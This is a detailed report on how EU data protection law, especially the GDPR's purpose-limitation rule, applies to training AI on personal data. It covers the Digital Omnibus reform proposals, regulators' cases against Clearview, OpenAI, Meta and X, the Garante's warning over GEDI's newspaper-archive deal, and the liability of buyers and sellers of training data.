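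Under one proposed change, further use of personal data for research would automatically count as compatible with the original purpose, and the GDPR would define scientific research for the first time, according to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. The Commission's definition, reproduced in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), includes technological development and demonstration. The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

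The other change, a new Article 88c, would have confirmed that a controller may rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for developing and operating AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. A related amendment to Article 9 would have allowed some sensitive data to remain in training sets.

#### The Council's retreat and return

The governments in the Council first removed much of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that dropped the new definitions of personal data and scientific research in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the 20 February version, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), kept a recital under which research reuse needs no check under Article 6(4).

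In April the governments also rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe (2026) noted that this went further than the EU's data protection regulators had asked. In February the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported the AI provision, provided that legislators added safeguards. The Council moved the recognition of legitimate interests into a recital.

Industry groups objected in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty and that national regulators might interpret it differently. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the surviving reforms had largely moved into recitals and guidance from the Board, giving the Board more power. AAVIT, an industry association, reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that governments had hoped to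 agree by the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time.

Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and brought the AI article back as Article 88bis. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and approved a revised mandate two weeks later. A definition of research also returned.

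#### What the October text would change

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Article 88bis allows a controller to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when it develops or operates an AI system or model. The controller must still weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who may object under Article 21. Sensitive data may remain in a training set only if it got there incidentally. A controller that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

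The right to object is weaker than in the Commission's version, which made it unconditional. Someone who objects under Article 21 normally has to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

Another new provision, Article 25a, affects the first question in the list, whether the data is personal at all. Under it, pseudonymised data is not personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people in it. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. Cornelißen advises companies that buy pseudonymised training data to watch this provision closely. A developer that buys pseudonymised text records might fall outside the regulation, and would then have no duty to ask why the data was originally collected. Voice recordings are a harder case because software or an acquaintance may recognise the speaker.

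#### Critics and defenders

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the mandate "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and predicts that Google, Meta and Microsoft could use decades of collected data almost without limit. It also argues that the safeguards in Article 88bis add nothing, because Articles 21 and 24 already apply to all processing. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), teachers' unions urge governments to reject Article 88bis, arguing that it would expose the data of students and educators to AI companies.

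Noyb is right that the safeguards are mostly existing law. But on Cornelißen's reading the balancing exercise would remain, so noyb's claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful goes too far. The claim also leaves out purpose limitation. Article 88bis would supply a legal basis, but a social network with 15 years of private messages would still have to show that training is compatible with the reasons people wrote them. The network would presumably reply that legislators who expressly approved AI training cannot have meant to block it through another rule, and Article 88bis would make that reply more plausible than it is today.

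Defenders argue that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and that the article would only codify this practice so that a start-up does not face 27 interpretations. White reports that Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said the changes would cut compliance costs. White also cites Lokke Moerel, a privacy lawyer who supports neither side fully and thinks the Commission's version created more problems than it solved.

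Noyb says the Council approved the AI clause with Germany's support, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Both may be correct, because Germany's reported objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

The research definition has had less attention than the AI article, but it could weaken purpose limitation more, because the five-factor test would no longer apply if training counts as research. The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the file have proposed opposing definitions. According to Wyber, Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and delete the sentence on commercial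 interests. Some amendments would state that developing, training and testing AI can be research. Others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude it.

Wyber, whose organisation represents libraries and researchers, thinks that such an exclusion would conflict with the EU's campaign to attract AI scientists. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, asks legislators to define research by its methods instead of its expected contribution to innovation. That would help contributors in one respect, because a company's work would not qualify as research merely because it produced something new.

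As of 5 December 2026, none of these changes to the GDPR is law, although the AI Act amendments that the Commission proposed alongside them have been in force since July. The Council has a negotiating mandate for the GDPR changes, but Parliament is still working on its own. Its industry and civil liberties committees share the file, have more than 1,000 amendments to work through, and expect a position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, a company in the EU that wants to train on old customer data must apply the existing Article 6(4).

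## Has the GDPR's purpose rule been enforced against AI training?

European regulators have hardly enforced the GDPR's purpose rule, Article 5(1)(b), against AI training. A breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have fined several companies that build or use AI, but nearly always because the company lacked a legal basis, told people too little, or both. The clearest findings of a purpose limitation breach came in 2022, against a face search engine and a Hungarian bank, and neither was about training a model.

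| Articles applied | Authority and date | Data | Sanction and present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5(1)(b)**, with 5(1)(a), 5(1)(e), 6, 9, 12–15 and 27 | Italy, February 2022 | Clearview AI's face images from the web | €20 million, a ban and an erasure order, which Clearview has reportedly ignored |
| **5(1)(b)** and **6(4)**, with 5(1)(a), 6(1), 12, 13, 21 and others | Hungary, February 2022 | Budapest Bank's recorded customer calls | About €650,000 |
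| 6 and 15, among others | UK, Greece and France, 2022; Netherlands, 2024 | Clearview AI's face images | £7.5 million (still in litigation), €20 million, €20 million and €30.5 million |
| 5(1)(a), 6 and 9, among others | Italy, January 2024 | City of Trento's camera footage, street audio and social media posts | €50,000 and an erasure order |
| 5(1)(a), 5(2), 6, 12, 13, 24, 25 and 33 | Italy, November 2024 | Web pages and chats that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT | €15 million, annulled in March 2026 |
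| 5(1)(a), 6, 12 and 13, among others | Italy, April 2025 | Conversations with Luka's chatbot Replika | €5 million, with a separate inquiry into training |
| Rules on notices, impact assessments and minors | Italy, July 2026 | Conversations on Character.AI | €158,000 |

### Clearview AI and Budapest Bank

Clearview AI, an American company, runs a search engine for faces. Its software copies photos from public websites, converts each face into a list of numbers, and stores the result with details such as the source and any location data in the photo. A police officer who uploads a photo of a stranger gets back similar faces and information about where they appeared.

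Clearview's database held more than 10 billion images when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ruled on it in February 2022. Some of the images were no longer on their original pages because the people in them had deleted them or made them private. Clearview argued that it had no European customers, that it worked like any other search engine, and that only its customers were controllers. The Garante replied that Swedish police had used the product, that Clearview itself chose the sources and the method, and that keeping a dated archive of someone's pictures amounts to monitoring that person.

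The Garante explained in two paragraphs why Clearview had breached purpose limitation. It reasoned that most of the people in the database had never heard of Clearview, and that posting a picture publicly did not mean they should expect a private company to use it for face recognition. Elsewhere in the decision it went further, writing that a photo posted on a social network remains tied to the purpose for which the person posted it.

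If regulators applied that principle consistently, it would rule out most copying of web pages for AI training, because hardly anyone posts a photo or a comment so that a developer can train on it. The Garante did not apply the principle to OpenAI two years later.

*Facial recognition* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, lists purpose limitation among the principles Clearview broke, along with transparency and storage limitation. The other European fines on the company rest on different provisions. The chair of the French regulator, the CNIL, ordered Clearview in November 2021 to comply with the GDPR's articles on legal basis, access and erasure, according to the CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019* (2022). Clearview ignored the order and two reminders, and the CNIL fined it €20 million in 2022. Noyb, which filed a criminal complaint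 against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, says the company has disregarded the EU decisions. Purpose limitation made no practical difference to the outcome, since Clearview also had no legal basis.

The Hungarian case is much closer to the electricity supplier's recorded calls. Budapest Bank recorded customer service calls and told callers this was for quality assurance and to prevent complaints. Software then searched the recordings for keywords and signs of emotion and ranked the callers so that staff could ring back the unhappiest ones. Hungary's regulator fined the bank 250 million forints, partly because this use went beyond what the bank had told people. Training a model on the same recordings would raise similar questions, but the regulator did not have to answer them in this case.

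### Trento's cameras

The city of Trento, in northern Italy, took part in two EU-funded research projects. Marvel aimed to detect dangerous situations in public places automatically, and Protector looked for threats to places of worship. According to *Garante; NO all'intelligenza artificiale che viola la privacy* (2024), a notice by the Italian builders' association ANCE, Marvel used footage from cameras the city had already installed for urban security and sound from microphones installed for the project. The projects also collected posts from Twitter and YouTube.

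The city had filmed people in the street to keep order, then gave the film to researchers developing AI, which is a simple case of purpose drift. Yet the Garante's decision of 11 January 2024 rested mainly on the lack of a legal basis. Statewatch's *Italy*, a report by a civil liberties group, explains that scientific research is not among the city's official functions, and that the laws the city cited did not justify such intrusive processing. The processing was already unlawful without a legal basis, so the regulator had little reason to dwell on whether research was compatible with street security.

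The Garante rejected the city's argument that its data was anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR, because the city's techniques did not prevent someone from re-identifying the people recorded. It fined the city €50,000, halved if paid within 30 days, and ordered it to erase the data. Comune di Trento's *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025), a written question by two councillors, shows how hard it can be to follow up on such an order. Almost two years after the decision, they were still asking the mayor whether the city had erased the recordings.

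### The Italian case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later the Garante's president temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The leak prompted the order, but the regulator also objected that OpenAI had not told people it had collected their data for training, had no evident legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages. Another concern was that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people.

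On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets them out. OpenAI had to:

- explain the training in a notice for users and for people who had never used ChatGPT;
- give both groups a way to object;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
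- show users the notice before they registered;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interests;
- ask users their age, and later introduce proper age verification;
- run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance.

None of the Garante's conditions required OpenAI to test whether training was compatible with the purposes for which people had published their data. OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis for training and reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions then due, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI handled the required information campaign less well, placing an interview and advertisements in two newspapers without agreeing the content with the Garante.

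OpenAI also told the Garante that its training data came from public web pages, material licensed from other companies, and text from its users and paid trainers. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the company later specified that 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and 1% came from licences. If a stated purpose was lost when data was sold, this most likely happened in the licensed data, but the breaches the Garante eventually found do not concern that data.

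#### The fine

The Garante decided the case on 2 November 2024 and published its decision on 20 December. It imposed a fine of €15 million, which was 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, and ordered a six-month information campaign on television and radio, in newspapers and online. The breaches were as follows:

- OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first draft of its impact assessment dated from 24 February 2023.
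- Its privacy policy existed only in English, was hard to find before registration, and did not mention training on the data of people who were not users.
- It had no age checks.
- It reported the March leak to Ireland's regulator, on the assumption that Ireland would tell the others, and not to the Garante.
- It had not run the campaign as ordered.

This list does not include Article 5(1)(b), although the Garante considered a question about purpose. OpenAI's policy had told users that the company would use their chats to improve its service. According to Chiara, the Garante found this too generic for users to connect it with something as specific and new as training generative AI models. South Korea's regulator had reached nearly the same conclusion about Scatter Lab's phrase "new service development", but it ruled that the company had exceeded its stated purpose, whereas the Garante treated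 the vague wording as a failure to inform people.

The regulator could have applied both the transparency rule and the purpose rule. Choosing transparency mattered because OpenAI could fix a bad notice by rewriting it, but that would not fix an incompatible use of chats people had already typed.

#### The annulment

OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and confirmed that the appeal had automatically suspended the campaign. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

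In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge, Damiana Colla, accepted one of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction, and did not consider the other nine, so the judgment does not address whether OpenAI's training broke the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator of the country where a company has its main or only EU office takes the lead on data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment.

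The Garante argued that this left it free to punish breaches that had ended by that date. It had sent Ireland only the questions that were still open, such as whether legitimate interests could justify the training at all and whether ChatGPT's false statements breached the accuracy rule. Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company sets up an EU office. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante took this to exclude finished ones, but Colla read "mainly" as describing which cases are most common.

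She also argued, on practical grounds, that a regulator's jurisdiction should not depend on whether a breach has ended, because lawyers often disagree about that. Other national regulators had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. The exceptions for purely local cases, urgent measures and cases the lead regulator declines did not apply.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary for the European Law Blog, disputes this reasoning. It argues that Ireland's powers come from OpenAI's Irish office, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the office existed. If so, the judgment took the case away from Italy without giving it to another authority. The commentary also warns that the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek could defeat about a dozen European investigations at once by opening an EU office shortly before a fine. The authorities can investigate it separately now because it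 has no such office.

The weakness is real, but the gap in enforcement is still hypothetical. The Board's opinion assumes that the lead regulator will continue the transferred case, and no Irish decision has refused to do so. But the opinion is not binding, and the judge did not explain where Ireland would get its power over events in 2022. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. No appeal has been reported, and the Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website, according to its notice.

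### Meta's training on public posts

In June 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train its AI models on their public posts, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. Noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing among other things that Meta had described a technology and not a purpose, because "AI" could mean anything from a chatbot to personalised advertising.

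Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead regulator under the GDPR, persuaded the company to pause. The DPC then requested Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the pause lasted nearly a year, during which Meta improved its notices and objection forms, removed identifying details from training data and added filters to the models' output. Meta restarted in May 2025.

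A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. After the summary examination that urgent proceedings allow, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It took into account that Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could already find, and that users could object or make their posts private. It also rejected a claim that Meta was breaking the EU's Digital Markets Act by combining data from its different services.

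Hamburg's data protection regulator had begun its own urgent proceedings and dropped them a few days later. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation, SOMI, because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. The Cologne ruling is therefore more informative, but it was provisional and did not settle whether AI training is compatible with the reasons someone had for posting publicly on Facebook in 2009.

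The €805 million Italian fine on Meta reported in November 2026 is unrelated to this dispute. Garante Privacy's *Facebook* announced the fine, and Anadolu Ajansı's *İtalya Verileri Koruma Kurumu, Meta'ya 805 milyon avro ceza kesti* explains that the Facebook app had gained access to photos and videos on Android phones without specific permission.

### X and Grok

X, formerly Twitter, began using Europeans' public posts in May 2024 to train Grok, a chatbot built by its sister company xAI. Many users could not refuse until July, when X introduced an opt-out setting. In August the DPC applied urgently to the Irish High Court, the first time a lead regulator had made such an application over AI. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, and the case ended on 4 September when X made that commitment permanent.

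Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as a permanent suspension of the processing, but X's commitment covered only posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 and did not stop it from training on others. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on European users' posts. It said it would examine, among other things, whether the processing was lawful and transparent, again the two usual grounds. A second inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images of real people that Grok generated.

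### Why are there so few decisions?

The one-stop-shop explains much of the delay, because the other authorities had to wait for Ireland once it took the lead. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the Board set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that, shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another national regulator said its own OpenAI decision was ready and about to come out. That decision had not appeared by March 2026.

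A regulation that the EU adopted in late 2025 should help by setting a 15-month deadline for most cross-border investigations from 2027, with extensions for complex ones.

Regulators also have reason to fear losing in court. In the same month as the OpenAI judgment, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court mostly agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. A regulator that pursues a large developer has to expect years of litigation. Italy's regulator has achieved little in three years of work on OpenAI.

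Neither point explains why the regulators who did act didn't rely on purpose limitation. The Garante had no lead regulator to defer to when it dealt with Luka, the American company behind Replika, but its decision still rested on legal basis, information given to users and age checks. The Character.AI case was similar. The news agency Radiocor reports failings in the privacy notice, a late impact assessment and weak protection for minors.

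Difficulty of proof partly explains the lack of enforcement. The Garante could find that OpenAI had no documented legal basis by asking for the document and checking its date. It would have had to establish why people published their data across millions of websites to find that training broke purpose limitation. But the controller bears the burden of proof, which reduces this difficulty. A regulator could ask a company such as Meta, which collected the posts itself, for its compatibility assessment, and fine it if it had none.

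The overlap with legal basis probably matters most. People's reasonable expectations count in both the legitimate interests test and the compatibility test. In its Clearview decision, the Garante even presented purpose limitation as a factor in the legitimate interests test. Once a regulator has decided that people could not have expected a use, it gains little by deciding this again under another article.

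The Garante's Clearview decision quotes the Board's 2020 guidelines on video footage, which say that anyone who passes footage to a third party for a new purpose must satisfy Article 6(4), while the recipient must identify its own legal basis. On that view, if a shop sells its camera footage to a developer, the shop must answer for the change of purpose. Regulators have mostly investigated developers, so they have mostly asked about legal basis. Trento and Budapest Bank were exceptions, because the city supplied footage from cameras it had installed and the bank analysed its own calls.

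A developer can often make a respectable argument for legitimate interests, particularly since the Board's 2024 opinion and the Cologne ruling. Compatibility is a separate requirement, but no regulator has yet tested a developer on it after accepting its legal basis. Purpose limitation is therefore easy to neglect in these cases, where it should matter most.

### The case for negotiating

Regulators say that persuading a company early protects people better than fining it years later. When X made its commitment permanent in September 2024, the DPC's chair, Des Hogan, welcomed the result as protecting the rights of people in the EU. His fellow commissioner Dale Sunderland hoped the Board's forthcoming opinion would make regulation more proactive and consistent across Europe. The Garante has also tried to act before harm occurs, for example by warning the newspaper publisher GEDI in 2024 about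 its plan to share its archives with OpenAI.

The record gives them some support. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI had written a notice about training, let people opt out and asked users their age. The changes applied to everyone in Europe whose data OpenAI collected, and they stayed in place after the fine was annulled. The DPC held up Meta's training for nearly a year, far longer than any court did. A fine on a developer that had already finished training would have done less for contributors, because their data would already have been in the model.

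Negotiation has drawbacks that the regulators mention less often. A company that reaches an agreement with the DPC does not have to admit a breach, and the DPC does not have to publish its legal reasoning. A smaller developer deciding whether it may train on ten years of customer messages can learn from Meta's experience that it should offer an objection form, but not how a regulator would apply the five factors to old data. Cross-Border Data Forum similarly distinguishes engagement that improves particular practices from decisions that clarify the rules for the whole market.

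Unlike orders, agreements also depend on the company's good faith. The DPC asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working, so the first detailed assessment came from the company itself, five months after training resumed.

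## Who answers for bought data that was wrongly collected, and what happens to the model?

Unlike most European cases about AI training, the Garante's November 2024 warning to GEDI went to the company that held the data, before any data had changed hands. GEDI, then owned by the Agnelli family's holding company Exor, publishes the Italian newspapers la Repubblica and La Stampa.

### GEDI's newspaper archive

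GEDI signed an agreement with OpenAI on 24 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced it two days later as a partnership that would give ChatGPT's users attributed quotes and links from GEDI's publications. According to MediaLaws' legal commentary *The GEDI-OpenAI Case*, the agreement's two purposes were to let ChatGPT's users search GEDI's articles in real time and read summaries written by OpenAI's software, and to let OpenAI use the articles to train its models and improve its services.

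The Garante asked for information, and on 19 November it received GEDI's impact assessment, a document in which a data controller describes a risky use of data and the safeguards for it. The legal news service DataGuidance reports that sensitive data and data about criminal convictions would go to OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. GEDI's stated legal basis was its legitimate interest in journalism.

On 27 November the Garante formally warned five companies in the group that the plan was likely to break the GDPR. A warning of this kind concerns processing that has not yet happened, so it carries no fine. The regulator had several objections:

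- Legitimate interests is not among the exceptions in Article 9, so it cannot justify disclosing sensitive data.
- It was unclear how an interest in journalism could justify training by OpenAI, which is not a news organisation and whose training GEDI would not control.
- People had not received adequate information about the plan.
- GEDI could not guarantee their rights, because anyone who wanted to object to the training would have to approach OpenAI.

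Newspapers can print much sensitive information without consent because EU countries exempt journalism from parts of the GDPR. La Repubblica might lawfully have reported in 2019 that police had arrested a named man for fraud, or that a politician was seriously ill. The exemption protects reporting, and the Garante doubted that a publisher could extend it to a software company by signing a licence.

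According to Tech Monitor, GEDI replied that the agreement did not involve selling personal data, that the project had not started, and that OpenAI would receive no content until the reviews were complete. The last two points explain why there was nothing to punish. The first is weak, because an article that names the arrested man contains his personal data however the contract is worded. Semeraro's *Italian watchdog warns publisher GEDI against sharing data with OpenAI* quotes the Garante's statement that newspaper archives contain "the stories of millions of people".

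Little seems to have happened since the warning. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation*, an entry in a database of regulation, still described the case as under investigation in May 2026 and listed no later step. Digital Policy Alert also records that the Garante said in September 2024 that it was watching a similar agreement between OpenAI and RCS MediaGroup, another large Italian publisher. Hersey (2024), in *OpenAI’s Italian plan in doubt as watchdog warns GEDI over content deal*, expected that regulators elsewhere might raise the same concerns about other publishers' deals.

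In its annual report, Garante (2025) lists the provisions at risk as Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 and Chapter III, which sets out people's rights. Purpose limitation is missing from this list too, although the objection that AI training is not journalism is an objection about purpose. That objection applies much more strongly to training than to search. A reader who follows a link from ChatGPT to la Repubblica sees the article where the newspaper published it. GEDI could also remove an article from a search feed in a day, but could not remove it from a model that OpenAI had already trained.

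Under the Garante's Article 9 objection, no publisher could license a whole newspaper archive for training without first finding and removing details of people's illnesses, religious beliefs and political opinions, which every large archive contains. Yet nearly all the data for the first stage of OpenAI's training came from public sources, which could easily include news sites. It is easier to stop a publisher that negotiates openly than a developer that copies its pages. The Garante had tried to address copying in May 2024 with a note suggesting how website operators could prevent others from collecting personal data for AI training.

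### What the seller and the buyer each owe

If the sale had gone ahead, GEDI would have needed a legal basis for disclosing the articles and an Article 9 exception for the sensitive ones. It would also have had to show that disclosure for training was compatible with its reasons for holding them, and inform people before the new use began.

GEDI blurred the difference between a purpose and an interest when it chose a legal basis. The French regulator CNIL explains in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* that a purpose is the specific reason for using data, while an interest is the wider benefit that the company or someone else hopes to gain. GEDI could have relied on OpenAI's interest in better models, since the GDPR allows a controller to rely on a third party's interest. It would then have had to weigh that interest, without calling it journalism, against the interests of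 the people in the articles.

A seller's duties continue after the sale, because Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that corrects or erases someone's data to tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a court acquitted the man arrested for fraud and la Repubblica corrected its report, GEDI would have to tell OpenAI. This is one of the few GDPR rules that require sellers to pass on information about a contributor's wishes or circumstances to buyers, but it works only if the seller kept a list of them.

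As a controller in its own right, OpenAI would have needed its own legal basis and an Article 9 exception. It would also have had to give the people in the articles the notice that Article 14 requires from a company that did not collect the data itself. That notice is due within one month, or sooner if the company contacts them or passes the data to someone else before then.

Newspaper archives seldom include the addresses of the people they mention, so OpenAI could probably have relied on the exception for disproportionate effort and published a general notice. The man in the report would then have learned of the sale only if he read OpenAI's website. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the CNIL recommends that the notice for a model that retains personal data also explain the risk of someone extracting the data, the safeguards, and how to report a problem.

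If the sale harmed him because a model repeated the accusation and an employer believed it, Article 82 gives him a right to compensation. If seller and buyer were both involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, he could claim the whole amount from either, and the company that paid could recover the other's share. A company escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. Lawyers could dispute whether a sale and the training that follows it are the same processing.

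Fines depend more on what the buyer knew. In its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not think it was breaking the law. A developer that made sensible enquiries and was deceived therefore has a defence against a fine, but the regulator can still order it to erase the data.

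Other industries have had the same problem. In its report for 2024, the Garante criticised telemarketing companies that did not check contact lists they had acquired from third parties. People on a marketing list notice the calls and complain, unlike callers who never learn what happened to a recording.

### What a buyer has to check

The CNIL has said more than most regulators about how far a buyer must look into the past of a dataset. Its central rule, summarised in CNIL's *AI system development*, is that a developer must not reuse a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be plain to anyone who looked. It recommends that a developer reusing a public dataset ask itself, and write down:

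- whether the dataset's documentation says where the material came from;
- whether it plainly originated in a crime, such as hacking, or a court or regulator has already ordered someone to withdraw it;
- whether there is enough information about the collection to remove any obvious doubt;
- whether it includes health details, political views, criminal records or similar material, which calls for a closer look.

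The CNIL expects the same checks from a developer that buys data from a broker, and advises the two companies to sign a contract that makes those checks easier. The buyer does not have to confirm that the original collector met every GDPR obligation. But if people in the dataset later present evidence of a problem, the developer has to investigate.

This division of labour is fair for a university that downloads a well-known public dataset, but it protects the customer who rang her electricity supplier much less. A vendor could truthfully describe its product as "customer service calls, European utilities, 2021 to 2024" and name the suppliers and the recording equipment. No court has ruled the data unlawful, nobody stole it, and its documentation looks complete. The developer could pass every check except the one on sensitive data without learning that the supplier had told its customers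 only about quality control. The checks are good at finding stolen data but poor at finding purpose drift, which leaves no visible trace in the recordings.

European regulators expect something similar from a company that acquires a finished model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) wrote in Opinion 28/2024 that such a company should carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The company should consider where the data came from, including whether it was leaked, and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The EDPB expects a more detailed assessment when the model poses more risk to the people in its training data. For example, a hospital that licenses a model trained on patient records would have to investigate more than a shop that licenses one to sort its stock photos.

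Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare in writing that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB said regulators may take this declaration into account, but it may not settle the matter, since the provider writes it. The law firm Orrick, in *EDBP Opinion on AI Models and Personal Data Has Implications* (2025), advises companies to deal with these questions before they sign anything. A seller is most likely to answer then, because the buyer can still walk away.

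### What warranties and indemnities do

Buyers usually also ask the seller for a promise, such as a warranty or an indemnity. A warranty is a statement in a contract that something is true, for example that the seller collected all the recordings lawfully and has the right to license them for training. If the statement is false, the buyer can claim damages. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, such as the cost of defending a claim by someone whose voice is in the dataset.

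These clauses help because a seller that has to sign a warranty may check its records first, and a seller that refuses to sign gives the buyer useful information. They also put the cost on the seller, which is better placed to know what contributors were told. A careful contract can also require the seller to hand over its notices, pass on withdrawals of consent and let the buyer inspect a sample.

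Warranties and indemnities for bought data fail in predictable ways. Sellers often limit a warranty to what they know, which gives the buyer little protection if the vendor never asked its own suppliers how the data was collected. Indemnities are usually capped, and in some countries a company may not be able to enforce one that covers a regulator's fine. An indemnity also depends on the seller's ability to pay. After the voice-cloning company Lovo filed for bankruptcy, for example, a customer with an indemnity from it would have had to claim alongside the other creditors.

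The main problem for contributors is that the contract protects the developer, not them. A vendor's warranty that everyone consented doesn't create consent or give the developer a legal basis it otherwise lacks. If the warranty is false, the vendor pays the developer. The customer whose voice is in the dataset gets nothing from the contract, normally cannot enforce it, and probably doesn't know it exists.

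Warranties can even discourage buyers from checking the data. In some legal systems, a buyer that knew a warranty was false when it signed may lose the right to claim under it. A developer's lawyers could therefore see a risk in examining the dataset too closely, although data protection law favours careful checks.

A contract can give rights to people who did not sign it, if the parties intend it to. The European Commission's standard clauses for sending personal data outside the EU let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the clauses directly against both the sender and the recipient. Dataset licences could do the same, for instance by letting a contributor enforce a ban on cloning her voice. A vendor has no commercial reason to offer this unless buyers or regulators demand it.

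### When a model was trained unlawfully

Developers have often finished training by the time anyone discovers a problem with the data. The last part of Opinion 28/2024 covers what happens next in three scenarios. "Unlawful" there means that the developer had no valid legal basis, so the scenarios don't cover a developer that had a legal basis but used data for an incompatible purpose, although regulators could reason similarly about that case.

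Suppose a speech company trained a voice model on the supplier's calls without a legal basis, and parts of the calls can be recovered from the model.

If the company that trained the model also uses it, the regulator can affect the product by acting against the training. An order to delete the unlawfully processed data would also prevent the company from using that data later. Without such an order, what happens to the model depends on the circumstances, including whether training and running it have separate purposes. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the regulator should count the unlawful training against it, partly because callers would not expect their data to be used this way.

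If the speech company licenses the model to a bank, the bank is a controller for its own use. The regulator would examine both companies and check whether the bank had made the enquiries described above. A bank that licensed the model after a regulator had publicly fined the speech company would struggle to claim it did not know about the problem. Article 19 may also require the speech company to tell the bank about any erasure. Technical protections count in the bank's favour, especially output filters the bank cannot switch off.

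If the speech company has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the EDPB says that the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. The GDPR would still cover new personal data that the bank's customers typed or spoke into the model. Under the same EDPB opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer cannot meet this standard just by saying that its model is anonymous.

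This third scenario is the most generous to developers. A company could take millions of recordings without permission, train a model that memorises none of them, and keep a valuable product it could not have built without them. Defenders can reply that data protection law protects people through their data, so running a model that retains no trace of them can't harm their privacy. This position is consistent, but it gives a developer who is confident that the model won't repeat its training data little reason to check where that data came from.

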